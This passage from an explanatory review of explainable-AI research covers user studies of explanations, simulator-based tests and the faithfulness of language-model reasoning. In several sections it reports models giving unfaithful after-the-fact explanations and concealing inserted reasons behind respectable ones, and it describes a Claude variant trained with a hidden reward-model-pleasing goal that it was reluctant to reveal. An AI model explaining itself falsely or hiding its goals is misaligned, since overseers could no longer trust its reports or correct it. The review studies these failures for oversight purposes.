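The researchers suspect that effort explains the reversal. People predicting an AI's answer have to study its explanation, but people making a decision can skip the explanation and accept the advice. A follow-up with eleven people fits this account. They thought aloud while judging the meals, which presumably made them attend to the explanations, and eight preferred the similar meals, as people had in the prediction task.

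The two explanations differed in several ways, including that one used pictures and the other used words, so we can't tell from the study what helped people catch errors. The results are still evidence against choosing a design because it is popular. They also give a reason to doubt that replacing questionnaires with prediction tests is enough, since an officer may predict the network well when told to study it and still accept its mistakes when busy.

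### Explanations without information

In Ellen Langer's experiment, people who asked to jump the copier queue usually succeeded even when their reason contained no information. Researchers call such explanations placebic. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) tested whether questionnaires can distinguish placebic explanations from what they call actionable ones, which contain something people can use.

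The study's 189 participants chose the ages at which imaginary Americans should start drawing Social Security, the public pension, to collect the most over their lifetimes. Starting later means larger monthly payments but fewer of them. After each of ten practice scenarios, participants saw the best age, which came from an online calculator, and their own error. The 63 people in the first group saw nothing more. Another 63 also read placebic explanations, for example that starting at 70 would bring this person the most in the long run. The remaining 63 read actionable explanations, for example that this person would live long and should therefore start late to increase the monthly payments. Everyone then took a test of ten new scenarios without explanations.

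The average test error was 2.87 years with no explanations, 3.05 with placebic ones and 2.52 with actionable ones. The actionable group did significantly better than the placebic group. Compared with the group without explanations, it earned significantly higher bonuses for accuracy, but its errors were not significantly lower (p = 0.07). Placebic explanations were no better than none. Even the actionable group was far from mastering the task, since the largest possible error was eight years.

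A questionnaire at the end produced three scores. Satisfaction with the practice section did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.099), but that doesn't mean they were equally satisfied. Shymanski and colleagues also tested whether the placebic and actionable groups' scores were equivalent to within half a point on a seven-point scale. They could not show equivalence for the practice section, but they could for satisfaction with the agent, which they measured with statements such as "I enjoyed the AI agent." For the third score, on how much the explanations had helped, they found neither a significant difference nor equivalence. Only one of the three scores therefore supports their summary that users found both kinds of explanation equally satisfying.

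People who were more satisfied with the practice section tended to make smaller errors on the test (correlation −0.39). But participants saw their errors and bonuses throughout the test and filled in the questionnaire afterwards, so their ratings may have reflected their scores more than any feeling of having understood.

### Why keep the questionnaire?

A test score doesn't show whether an officer will open the explanations later. She may do well on the test and still ignore them if she finds them tedious. Buçinca and colleagues accept that ratings of preference and trust may predict whether people intend to attend to an AI's explanations and follow its advice, and they want researchers to use these ratings alongside measures of performance.

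Perceived understanding may also affect whether people ask further questions or contest a decision. Hoffman and colleagues list questions that lead people to seek an explanation, such as why the system didn't do something else, or what to do when it gets something wrong. Someone who feels she already has the answers has little reason to ask. An applicant might accept a mistaken refusal because a fluent letter made her feel well informed. A test of how well she can predict the network would not detect this. Researchers can ask her whether she would appeal, but counting actual appeals, where possible, would give better evidence.

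The timing of the questions also matters, because users may judge a system differently before and after using it. In *Progressive Disclosure*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) had 100 people write text while a program estimated its mood. One version showed only the overall estimate, and the other also coloured each word by its effect on the estimate. Users expected the more detailed version to perform better but no longer thought so after using it, possibly because the colours distracted them.

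### Combining ratings with a scored task

*Measures for explainable AI* recommends that people who predict a system's output also rate their confidence and explain each prediction in their own words. Mueller and colleagues similarly favour prediction tasks followed by interviews.

Confidence is most useful as a percentage, because researchers can then compare it directly with accuracy. Suppose two loan officers each predict 14 of the network's 20 decisions correctly, an accuracy of 70%. The first says she is 90% sure every time, so she is overconfident by 20 percentage points. The second is 90% sure of ten predictions and gets nine right. He says the other ten are guesses, which is 50% confidence, and gets five right. His average confidence matches his accuracy, and he knows which applications to check again. Chromik's participants rated their confidence from "very unconfident" to "very confident".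 Their ratings showed that the online group was more confident than the moderated one even though its predictions were further off, but they can't show how overconfident either group was, because "confident" has no defined level of accuracy.

Asking users to state the rule a model follows can reveal understanding that their predictions don't. In *Improving User Mental Models of XAI Systems with an Inclusive Design Approach* (Hamid, Moussaoui and colleagues, 2024), 69 people watched two AI agents play a variant of tic-tac-toe. Before each of one agent's moves, participants predicted it, gave their reasons and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. About half used a version of the display that its developers had revised to suit a wider range of problem-solving styles. This group's written answers showed significantly better mental models, but its members predicted the moves no better than the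 others. Either the test moves didn't cover what they had learned, or that knowledge didn't help them predict moves. Written answers also take work to score. The researchers sorted them into 35 concepts, and pairs of researchers independently coded at least a fifth of the answers to check agreement.

A bank could have its officers rate their understanding and then predict 20 new decisions, giving a percentage for each. The officers would then write down the rule they think the network follows and rate their understanding again before seeing their scores. Asking for the rule after the predictions departs from the advice to collect reasons with each prediction, but it avoids prompting officers to study the explanations harder than they would at work. Baer and colleagues also collected ratings and asked for the rule only after the test predictions.

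## Does a model's written reasoning show how it works?

Suppose the bank asks a language model whether to lend to the applicant with two missed payments, and a loan officer reads the reasoning the model writes before its advice. She learns how the model reached its advice only if the written reasoning matches the computation that produced the advice. She also has to interpret the reasoning correctly, which is hard because a sentence that seems decisive may have had no effect on what the model wrote next. Researchers have tested separately whether written reasoning matches the computation and whether people interpret it correctly.

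### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes research on what happens inside the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku during simple tasks. The researchers look for patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and trace how one pattern leads to another. They can test a suspected link by altering a pattern. When the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a pattern for Texas appeared before the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced that pattern with one for California, the answer became "Sacramento".

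Anthropic also studied how Claude adds 36 and 59. People who learned addition at school add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, and add 3 + 5 + 1 to get 9, which makes 95. Inside Claude, one path estimates the sum while another works out its last digit, and the two then combine. If the estimate placed the sum between 88 and 97, for example, the answer would have to be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5. Yet when someone asks Claude how it got 95, it describes carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing it.

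A user who believes the explanation will still predict Claude's sums correctly, because both methods give 95, so a prediction test would probably not reveal the error. But Claude gave the explanation after the answer. If it had written out the carrying first, those words would have become part of its input and might have produced the answer. The example therefore shows that a model's explanation of an earlier answer can be unfaithful, but not that the reasoning it writes before answering can be.

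Anthropic's researchers also compared Claude's written reasoning with its internal activity, with mixed results. In a problem that required the square root of 0.64, they found internal activity that matched the written step of taking the square root of 64. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation that they found no sign of. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that led to the hinted result. The researchers' method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, so finding no sign of a calculation is weaker evidence than finding one. A person also needed a few hours to understand the results for a prompt of a few dozen words, and reasoning texts can run to thousands of words.

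### Putting words into the reasoning

An easier way to test reasoning text is to change it and see whether the answer changes. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They chose 50 requests for which the models almost always included a particular item, such as Albert Einstein in the list of scientists. They inserted a sentence into the reasoning text, and the model continued as if it had written the sentence itself.

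Some insertions gave an extreme reason for leaving Einstein out, hatred of humans. Others gave a more plausible one, that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. Each model produced 100 lists per request without an insertion, 100 with the extreme reason and 100 with the plausible one, which makes 45,000 lists. The researchers then asked the models why the item was missing, and another language model judged whether they gave the inserted reason as their own.

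| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists with the expected item, nothing inserted | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Same, after an extreme reason | 26.4% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| Same, after a plausible reason | 43.6% | 7.1% | 13.9% |
| Replies that gave the extreme reason | 5.1% | 17.9% | 1.0% |
| Replies that gave the plausible reason | 35.3% | 70.9% | 14.2% |

The insertions changed most of the lists, so reasoning text can influence an answer. But the inserted sentences read like orders, and the lists had no correct answer that might have led the models to ignore the insertions. The experiment doesn't show how much a model's own sentences usually influence its answers, or whether those sentences mention all the other influences.

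The later replies were a poor guide to what had happened. Models typically gave a respectable reason for leaving out Einstein, such as wanting to cover a diversity of fields. The rates in the table are low partly because the judge applied a strict standard. It is also unclear how many lists the rates cover. Hao and colleagues say in one place that the follow-up question went only to lists that left out the item, and in another that it went to all 30,000 lists with an insertion. If it went to all of them, DeepSeek-R1 was often asked to explain an omission it hadn't made, and as many as 63% of its replies for the lists that changed could have given the plausible reason. Even then, the rates for extreme reasons would be below 20% for every model.

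Hao and colleagues call this concealment. While Qwen3-8B was generating its replies, they found internal activity that resembled patterns for flattery (correlations of up to 0.56) and dishonesty (up to 0.41). Those are the highest values among the 50 items, not typical ones, so they are weak evidence of anything like an intention to deceive.

For someone checking a model, the reasoning text was much more informative than the later reply, because it included the sentence about Einstein and the reply usually gave a different explanation. A bank that wants to review its model's advice should therefore store the reasoning text when the model writes it, rather than rely on asking for reasons after an applicant complains.

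### Steps written after the answer is settled

A loan officer might decide to refuse an applicant as soon as she sees the missed payments, then write a page in which she weighs income against length of residence. Every sentence could be true and relevant, yet the page would misrepresent when she made up her mind. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in nine open models on seven sets of reasoning problems.

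After each step of the text, the researchers applied the logit lens, which converts a model's internal state into probabilities for possible next words. They counted the model as settled once the correct answer had a probability above 30%, then checked whether the text had stated that answer yet. The internal state and the text agreed at 61.9% of steps on average. Agreement depended heavily on the task. It was 91% for one model on a set of logic problems, but only 4% for another on a set of planning problems.

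In 58% of the roughly 168,000 mismatches the researchers detected, the text continued while the probability of the answer hardly changed. Replacing these steps with other text left the accuracy of the final answers essentially unchanged, whereas replacing neighbouring or randomly chosen steps lowered it more. When the researchers cut some texts short, answers were correct 7.8 percentage points more often after a cut at one of these steps than after a cut at a random step. Part of that difference is unsurprising, since a random cut may come before the model has found the answer, but the result suggests that the text after these steps was often unnecessary.

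Text that doesn't change the answer can still be useful as a check. If an officer adds up an applicant's points twice and gets the same total, the second count doesn't change the decision, but it would have if the first total had been wrong. These measurements can't distinguish a check that finds no error from padding. The logit lens also tracked only the correct answer, so a model that had settled on a wrong one would have looked undecided. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest current ones.

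Li and colleagues also found that reasoning text tended to improve accuracy most on the problems where it was the worst guide to when the answer had formed (correlation −0.42 across 35 combinations of model and problem set). One set of planning problems accounts for much of this result, so it may not hold generally. Still, it suggests that reasoning text can help a model reach the right answer without describing its computation well.

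### Right answers with invalid steps

Reasoning text may also fail as an argument. Natural language makes this hard to check automatically, so *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) uses artificial school maths problems for which a program can determine exactly which quantities each step needs. In one problem, each salt marsh has 21 manatees, and each manatee has 21 salivary glands and 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the intestine). The number of organs in one manatee is the number of glands plus the number of ilea. A solution that adds the number of manatees to the number of ilea gets the same total, because there are also 21 manatees, but the step makes no sense. The program marks the step as invalid, although checking only the arithmetic would not reveal the error.

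The researchers trained a small model only on valid solutions to problems that took up to 15 operations. They then tested it on 4,096 problems at each level of difficulty, including levels harder than any in its training.

| Operations needed | Correct answers | Correct answers with invalid steps | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 3,410 | 256 | 7.5% |
| 23 | 2,376 | 750 | 31.6% |

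Of the 750 invalid solutions at the hardest level, 384 had no error in form or arithmetic, so a reader could detect them only by comparing them with the problem. Luck explains some of the correct answers, since a model that always answered zero would be right about 15% of the time. Even so, the trend means that a bank that read a model's steps on routine applications and found them sound could not assume the same for unusual ones.

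Further experiments show that a text can help a model without making sense to a reader. When the researchers scrambled the first 10% of the sentences in each training solution, the resulting model answered about as accurately as the original at every level, although none of its solutions passed the check. With 30% scrambled, accuracy on 15-operation problems was 75%, compared with 25% for a model trained to answer without any steps. Another model was trained on problems paired with solutions to different problems, and it wrote irrelevant steps every time. It answered 82% of problems within its training range correctly, slightly fewer than the 88% for the model without steps, so the text seems to have contributed nothing.

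These models had 124 million parameters, about as many as the smallest version of GPT-2 from 2019, and the problems they were given followed a rigid format. Puduppully and colleagues don't claim that their figures apply to large commercial models, and they didn't measure faithfulness. A model may accurately record a faulty computation as an invalid step, or write a valid step that played no part in its answer.

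### Can readers tell which sentences mattered?

Even a reasoning text that influences the answer doesn't help a reader who misjudges which parts influenced it. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentences affected later ones. They deleted one sentence from a reasoning text, kept the others, and had the model generate a later sentence again. If the new sentence differed in meaning from the original, they counted the original as dependent on the deleted one. The models always picked the most probable next word, so random variation couldn't cause the difference.

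The texts came from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, which had both correctly solved the same 15 school maths problems. Another language model scored how similar the old and new sentences were on a ten-point scale. Levy and colleagues counted scores of 2 or less as a change and scores of 8 or more as no change, and left out the scores in between. They reviewed a sample of 200 sentences by hand and found all the judgements accurate.

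From these results they made 50 questions. Each one showed a maths problem and the reasoning text up to a target sentence, with four earlier sentences marked as options. Only one of the four had changed the target when deleted. As a hint, participants also saw the beginning of the sentence that the model had written instead. The 80 participants spoke English as their first language and had at least a bachelor's degree. They earned about £11 an hour, with a bonus of £2 for the top half and another £3 for the top quarter.

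Participants answered 29% of the questions correctly on average, and guessing would have given 25%. The best participant reached 48% and the worst 12%. People with a background in science or technology did no better than others, nor did those who used AI more often. Participants took 52 seconds per question on average, and answers that took longer were no more accurate. Only the model that produced the text made a clear difference. Accuracy was 38% on texts from DeepSeek-R1 but 21% on texts from Qwen-3, which is worse than guessing, so something in the Qwen-3 texts seems to have led readers to choose the wrong sentences.

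Levy and colleagues also examined the most popular answer to each question. At least half the participants agreed on 25 of the 50 questions. The abstract gives the accuracy of these shared answers as 42%, but the introduction, results and discussion give 40%. The correct figure must be 40%, which is 10 out of 25, because no whole number out of 25 makes 42%. The most popular answer was also right 40% of the time across all 50 questions. Levy and colleagues take this as a sign that agreement is a shared illusion. That seems slightly too harsh, because random choices would get 20 or more of the 50 right only about once in 70 attempts, so readers as a group picked up some information, though far too little to rely on.

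### What deleting a sentence can show

One of the 50 questions concerns James, who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target sentence in the model's text is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer is that it depends on the earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model began to write about what it should find first. Many readers would expect the target to depend on the earlier sentence that gives the length of a sprint, but deleting that sentence made no difference, presumably because the problem itself also gives the length.

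Scores were based on each sentence's meaning and its role in the solution, so a mere paraphrase would not have scored 2 or less. This answers a simple version of the objection that the deletion changed only the model's wording and not its reasoning.

But two sentences can differ completely in meaning and still belong to the same line of reasoning. The model that started by considering what to find may just have stated the length of a sprint a little later. In another question, about discounted glasses, the model had already reached a total of $64 when it wrote "Wait, is that right?" After the researchers deleted the opening words "Okay, let's see", it went on to state the total cost instead. The deletion removed a check, but the calculation was complete either way. The test therefore shows what the next sentence depends on, but not what the answer depends on.

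Repetition causes another difficulty. In a problem about sheep, the target sentence multiplies Seattle's 20 sheep by 4 to get the number in Charleston. The most popular option was an earlier sentence stating that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle. This counted as wrong because the text repeats the fact just before the target, so the model could do without the earlier copy. But the people who chose it were right about which fact the multiplication needed. The sentence immediately before the target is often the most obvious candidate, but it could never be an option because a model that lost it would write it again.

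So the objection is partly right. The study is good evidence that people can't tell which sentences influence a model's text, and that phrases a reader would skip can influence it. It is much weaker evidence that people misunderstand why the model answered $64. A test closer to the loan officer's needs would remove every mention of the missed payments from both the application and the reasoning text, then check whether the advice changed. Officers who had read the original text would try to predict the result.

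### Text that people find clear

If raw reasoning text is hard to read, a tidier version might serve users better. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, compared four kinds of text for questions about which events happened at the same time. The first was DeepSeek-R1's raw reasoning text. The second and third were summaries and explanations that another language model produced from that text. The fourth was a set of verified steps that an algorithm assembled from the relevant facts.

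The researchers used each kind of text to train four smaller models. Raw text produced the most accurate model in three of the four cases, and verified steps produced some of the least accurate. They then had 100 people (125 according to the introduction) rate the texts on a five-point scale, with 25 people assigned to each kind. For the statement "I understood the reasoning followed by the model", raw text scored 3.46, explanations 4.27, summaries 4.55 and verified steps 4.56. People also found raw text far more mentally demanding.

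Bhambri and colleagues conclude that the text a model learns from and the text a user reads should be separate. That is reasonable for training, but the study doesn't show whether the tidier versions would help users understand the model, because it measured only perceived understanding. Participants also rated whether the reasoning had helped them understand why the model reached its conclusion, and the verified steps scored highest, at 4.86 out of 5. However, an algorithm had written those steps, so they could show why an answer was correct but not how any model had reached it. The participants evidently couldn't tell. If a bank replaced its model's raw reasoning with a polished summary, its loan officers might be happier but know less about the model.

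### Tools for reading long texts

A summary of a model's reasoning can link to the original text. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) presents a display that divides a reasoning text into phases, such as defining the problem, finding a first solution and checking it. A language model labels and summarises the phases, and readers can click through to the original sentences. Eighteen people each studied three texts from DeepSeek-R1, one as plain text, one as a set of expandable blocks and one as a timeline.

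People's summaries of the model's strategy had a median score of 1.5 out of 2 with either display, compared with 1 for plain text. People also found the work easier with the displays. Their estimates of how much of the text went into checking were off by 0.3 percentage points with the displays and 14.6 with plain text, but that comparison isn't fair, because the displays showed the figure. The displays didn't help people judge whether the model's final answer was correct, which 17 of 18 people did with plain text, 17 with the blocks and 16 with the timeline. The problems were easy enough to check without help, so the study can't show whether the displays would help with harder ones.

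The displays did make it easy to see how much of the text came after the first solution. In a question about the dates of a medieval war, 88% of the steps were spent checking and refining a solution the model had already reached. One participant remarked that the model had already solved all three problems by the end of the second phase. This fits what Li and colleagues found by looking inside models, although a reader can see only when the answer appears in the text, and the model may have reached it earlier. Felder and colleagues make no claim about how accurately the text reflects the model's underlying process.

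Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, built a tool that looks for mistakes in a model's written reasoning. It checks factual statements against web searches and uses a logic program to test whether each step follows from earlier ones. It marks suspect steps in red and shows which later steps rely on them. One participant used it to trace a wrong answer back to a subtraction in which the model had borrowed from the thousands column without reducing the digit there. Another found a baseball statistic that the model had first qualified with "I'm not sure" and later treated as established fact.

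In a test on 13 reasoning texts, the tool found 80% of the errors, but only 31% of the steps it flagged were wrong. At those rates, in a text with 10 errors, it would flag about 26 steps, 18 of them false alarms, and miss two errors. A simpler method, which asked a language model about each sentence, found 66% of the errors with fewer false alarms. The 16 people who tried the tool rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors. Chen and colleagues had no comparison group that read plain text, so these ratings don't show that the tool made anyone better at finding errors.

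A reader can use such a tool to find a bad subtraction even if the text isn't faithful. If the model's advice rests on a false statement about the applicant, the officer has good reason to distrust the advice, whatever happened inside the model. Faithfulness matters when she finds no mistake and wants to conclude that nothing else influenced the advice. These tools can't support that conclusion because they examine only what the model wrote.

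### Reasons that never reach the page

To learn about reasons that a model doesn't write down, researchers have to look inside it, as Anthropic did with the sum of 36 and 59. Anthropic also describes a version of Claude trained with the hidden goal of catering to the biases of the models that score answers during training. This version was reluctant to reveal the goal when asked directly, but the researchers found internal activity that corresponded to it. Because the goal was put there on purpose, the result doesn't show how often such methods would find one that arose by accident. In 2025, Anthropic wrote only that these methods might help identify such hidden processes after further refinement.

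## Language models standing in for human readers

Researchers can test whether a model's explanation taught a loan officer something by asking her to predict what the model will do next, but such tests take a lot of time. A study that tests 18 models on 7,000 questions each, with and without explanations, needs 252,000 predictions. At one a minute, one person would need about two years of full-time work to make them. Researchers therefore often use a simulator, a language model that makes the predictions in a person's place.

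### From eagles to penguins

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, adapted counterfactual simulation to explanations in words. If a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. The explanation passes the test if the model does give that answer, even though penguins can't fly. The test has four steps:

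1. A model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. A language model writes related questions that the explanation should help with, up to ten per explanation.
3. A person or a simulator reads the original question, the answer and the explanation, and infers how the model will answer each new question. If the explanation doesn't settle a question, the reader sets it aside.
4. The researchers put the remaining questions to the model and count how often the reader was right.

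Chen and colleagues call the share of correct inferences precision. They also measure generality, which is higher when an explanation answers more varied questions. For example, the explanation "Humans do not consume meat" is more general than "Muslims do not consume pork".

In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca, and explained that most Moroccans are Muslim and don't commonly eat pork. A reader of that explanation would expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 answered that it isn't. The explanation was factually correct but would mislead a reader about how GPT-4 answers related questions.

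On yes/no questions, explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. Precision was unrelated to how plausible people found the explanations. The 80% doesn't show how much the explanations contributed, because there was no baseline without them.

People also disagree about what an explanation implies. Suppose a model explains that monkeys don't outlive humans by comparing their average lifespans. Some people think this settles how it will answer "Can turtles outlive sharks?", while others object that the explanation gives no lifespan for either animal. Chen and colleagues therefore told people to judge whether the explanation logically implied an answer, and to use common sense only to fill gaps. Even then, people agreed with each other moderately, at 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4 agreed with people almost as well,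 at 0.49, while GPT-3 reached only 0.34. On a second task, choosing the better of two replies, people agreed with each other at 0.27 and with GPT-4 at 0.30. GPT-4 was thus about as good a stand-in as another person, though agreement between people was itself limited.

### Normalized simulatability gain

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, added the missing baseline. Their simulators predict each answer twice, without the explanation and with it, and the researchers report the gain as a share of the largest one possible:

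normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For the officer whose accuracy rose from 60% to 80%, the measure is 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.5, so the explanations removed half of her errors. An officer who went from 90% to 95% would also score 0.5. A negative value means the explanations made predictions worse. The measure becomes unstable when the baseline is high. With 100 predictions and a baseline of 95%, one extra correct answer adds 0.2, compared with 0.025 at a baseline of 60%.

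Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. In most datasets, the model had to use a short description of a person to judge, for example, whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to leave. The two descriptions in a pair came from the dataset and differed in at most two details, such as age. Five language models served as simulators.

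The explanations improved the simulators' average accuracy for all 18 models. For GPT-5.2, it rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, a normalized gain of 35%. Gains ranged from 11% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 37% for a small Gemma 3 model. Larger Qwen 3 models gave more informative explanations, but there was no clear trend among the commercial models. Gains varied more by subject, averaging 43% for questions about diabetes and only 6% for moral dilemmas, where explanations from all four Gemma 3 models made predictions worse.

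Some of the remaining errors arise because a model may answer the same question differently on another occasion, rather than because of its explanations. For the largest Qwen 3 model, the measured normalized gain was 36%, but even a predictor that always knew the most likely answer would have reached only 78%.

Mayne and colleagues also tested whether any sensible explanation would have helped as much, by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations produced a higher normalized gain in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The researchers take this as evidence that models have information about themselves that an outsider can't observe. But the replacement explanations achieved about nine tenths of the gain (31.7% compared with 35.9% for the GPT-5 family), so most of the benefit could have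 come from another capable model that gave the same answer.

An average gain can also hide serious failures. Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of explanations left all five simulators with the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve and kill the men. Anyone who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue straight. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on this question.

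### The same questions for people and simulators

Neither the gain nor the misleading cases in that study involved human readers. Hong and Roth used both people and simulators in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, which started from yes/no questions of general knowledge. Language models wrote three sets of follow-up questions, and the researchers designed four more kinds of change:

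- **A changed assumption:** the original asks whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley, and the follow-up supposes that someone has modified them to the size, shape and weight of bowling pins.
- **A changed word:** "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" becomes "Could a cheetah outrun a sports car?"
- **A changed quantity:** "Do all birds fly?" becomes "Do some birds fly?"
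- **Added context:** a question about whether an animal is a good pet now mentions that it is a large wild tiger.

Explanations raised the accuracy of the weaker simulator, GPT-3.5 Turbo, by about 31 percentage points on average, and the accuracy of the stronger one, GPT-4.1, by about 15. GPT-4.1 had less room to improve because it was already more accurate without explanations. On questions with added context, for example, it started at 63% and GPT-3.5 Turbo at 41%.

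These gains are overstated because the simulators could decline to guess, and the researchers counted declining as a wrong answer. In one typical comparison, the weaker simulator attempted 57% of the questions without explanations and 91% with them. Its overall accuracy rose from 48% to 81%, but its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose only from 84% to 88%. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined, its overall accuracy would have risen from about 69% to 85%, about half the original gain.

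The human participants were 28 student volunteers who had to guess every time. They correctly predicted 61.4% of GPT-4's answers without explanations and 63.4% with them. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Accuracy rose by at most 6 points for any kind of question, and for one set it fell by 2 points. Participants worked without explanations first, so practice could account for such a small improvement. The paper's claim that explanations consistently improve accuracy for both people and simulators seems too strong for the human results.

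Participants' notes on how they made each guess suggest why the explanations helped so little. An explanation was useful when it stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question. When the follow-up changed a condition the explanation hadn't mentioned, people were often left unsure. Sometimes a persuasive detail led them away from a correct guess. Because the explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, one participant wrongly predicted that the model would judge police officers to be in danger.

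The simulator's yes/no predictions matched the participants' 60% of the time without explanations and 59% with them, compared with 50% for random guessing. This is much weaker support for simulators than Chen and colleagues found, perhaps because the readers in that study judged only what an explanation implied and could set unclear questions aside.

### Highlighted sentences and step-by-step reasoning

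*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used a simulator to compare kinds of explanation. Three small open models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, including some questions that the passages didn't answer. For each of 1,204 pairs of questions about the same passage, the simulator, GPT-5 mini, received a model's answer to one question and predicted that model's answer to the other.

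Some explanations came from feature attribution, in which a program changed parts of the passage to find which ones most affected the model's answer. A template then put the result into words, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", followed by those sentences. The others were the model's self-explanations and its reasoning text. The table gives the change in the percentage of answers that the simulator predicted exactly.

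| What the simulator read | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| An influential sentence and its key words | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| The most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| A fluent rewrite of the attribution by another language model | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| A self-explanation written after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
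| Reasoning text written before the answer | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

The plain template did far better than the fluent rewrite, so more readable explanations aren't necessarily more informative. More detail could also hurt, since adding key words to a sentence reduced the gain for all three models.

Reasoning text helped the simulator most, but much of the information in it was about the passage rather than the model. In one case, the follow-up question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The simulator guessed a date until it read in the reasoning text that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine. It then correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. The same information would have helped it predict the answer of any model that read the passage carefully.

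Hong and Roth tested this by giving the simulator Llama's reasoning text while it predicted the other two models. Accuracy rose by 18.2 points on average, compared with 20.3 points when the simulator read those models' own reasoning. As with Mayne and colleagues' borrowed explanations, only a small part of the benefit depended on the reasoning coming from the model being predicted.

The two studies disagree about which text helps more. Mayne and colleagues found that Qwen 3 models' explanations for users were more informative than their reasoning text, even though the reasoning text was about five times as long. One likely reason is that a patient's description is short and the simulator had already seen it in full, so the missing information was the model's criteria. A long passage leaves more room for reasoning text to point out facts that the simulator missed. The best format for a bank's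 questions about contracts may therefore not be the best for its loan decisions.

### Simulators that solve the task themselves

A simulator may also predict well without learning anything from the explanations. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) repeated and extended an earlier test in which simulators predict how a classifier will label short texts. The simulators saw 20 texts and the classifier's labels, with or without explanations, then predicted its labels for 20 more. The explanations were concepts the classifier had learned, influential words, or justifications written by a language model.

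The clearest failure was on film reviews. The researchers had chosen reviews so that the classifier was wrong about half of them, a precaution Hase and Bansal had also taken with people. Given only the class names, the simulators labeled more than 90% of the reviews correctly but matched the classifier only about half the time, because they were judging the reviews instead of predicting the classifier's output.

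Clearer instructions to the simulator don't always help. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tells its simulator that the model makes mistakes, so predicting the correct answer won't work. But when Poché and colleagues told a simulator to reproduce the classifier's label even where it disagreed, its predictions generally got worse.

Across all datasets, three of the four simulators matched the classifier on roughly 64% to 68% of texts. Concept explanations typically added one to three percentage points, and the other kinds added less or nothing. The fourth simulator did worse with most explanations than without them. The quality of the explanation also seemed to matter little. In a test with biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method's explanation for "dentist" listed words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry", while another's listed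 "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against it. The simulator scored 71.2% with either explanation.

On several datasets the simulators scored above 70% before they had seen any examples or explanations. A simulator that labelled every text correctly would score only 50%, so these simulators must have predicted at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. The same texts may be hard for both the simulators and the classifier. A loan officer who makes different mistakes from the classifier wouldn't have this advantage, and might learn more from the explanations than the simulators did.

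### Hidden class names

Hiding the class names, as Bin Rawshan and colleagues did for mushrooms, should stop simulators from solving the task themselves. A simulator choosing between "Class 0" and "Class 1" can't use its knowledge of surgeons until it works out which class surgeons belong to.

Poché and colleagues showed how this can go wrong with a deliberately useless explanation, which they call classes-as-concepts, that explains each class by its own name. When the class names are visible, the explanation attributes the prediction "surgeon" to the concept "surgeon", which gives the simulator no new information. When the names are hidden, the explanation links "Class 0" to the concept "surgeon" and so reveals what the label means. The simulator can then sort the biographies by itself, without any information about how the classifier tells a surgeon from a physician.

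With visible names, this explanation scored about the same as no explanation. With hidden names, it beat every genuine method and scored almost 14 points higher than no explanation. Removing the class names from the explanations wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a synonym or a description could give the class away too. The researchers recommend several remedies:

- Include extra cases that the classifier gets wrong, since these show what is particular to it.
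- Test a deliberately leaky explanation such as classes-as-concepts alongside the real ones. If it ranks first, the scores reward leaks.
- Use several simulators, preferably capable ones, and report the results for each.
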